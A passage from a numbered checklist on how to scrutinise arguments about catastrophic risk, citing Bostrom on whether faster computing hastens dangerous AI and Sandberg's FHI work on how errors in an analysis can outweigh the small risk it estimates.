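3. Look for the best argument on the other side. Bostrom gives one himself, that if nanotechnology is about to destroy humanity, people might want to gamble on AI as soon as possible.

4. Find the point at which the sign changes. The talk does not say how likely a nanotechnology disaster would have to be before faster hardware became good. A paper that gives such a figure lets readers compare it with their own estimates.

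5. Ask whether the effects left out really balance. It is reasonable to ignore a chance meeting at a chip factory, since it could as easily do good as harm. Slower progress in medicine is different, because there is a specific reason to expect it to do harm.

6. Consider how others will react, and whether the advice is safe if only some people follow it or if one person acts on it alone.

7. Test whichever parts of the argument can be tested. Bostrom feared that faster computers would let less skilled people build advanced AI. Researchers can study whether cheaper computing has had that effect so far, even though they cannot observe the far future.

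8. Allow for mistakes in the argument itself. Sandberg describes work at FHI on very small risks, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth, which found that the chance of an error in the analysis can exceed the risk it estimates. Suppose a paper puts a risk at one in a billion but has a one in 1,000 chance of being badly wrong, in which case the risk is one in 10,000. The overall risk is then about one in ten million, or a hundred times the paper's figure.

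9. Find out who has tried to prove the author wrong. Criticism from someone with different values and a different funder is worth more than agreement from five colleagues who learned the argument from one another.
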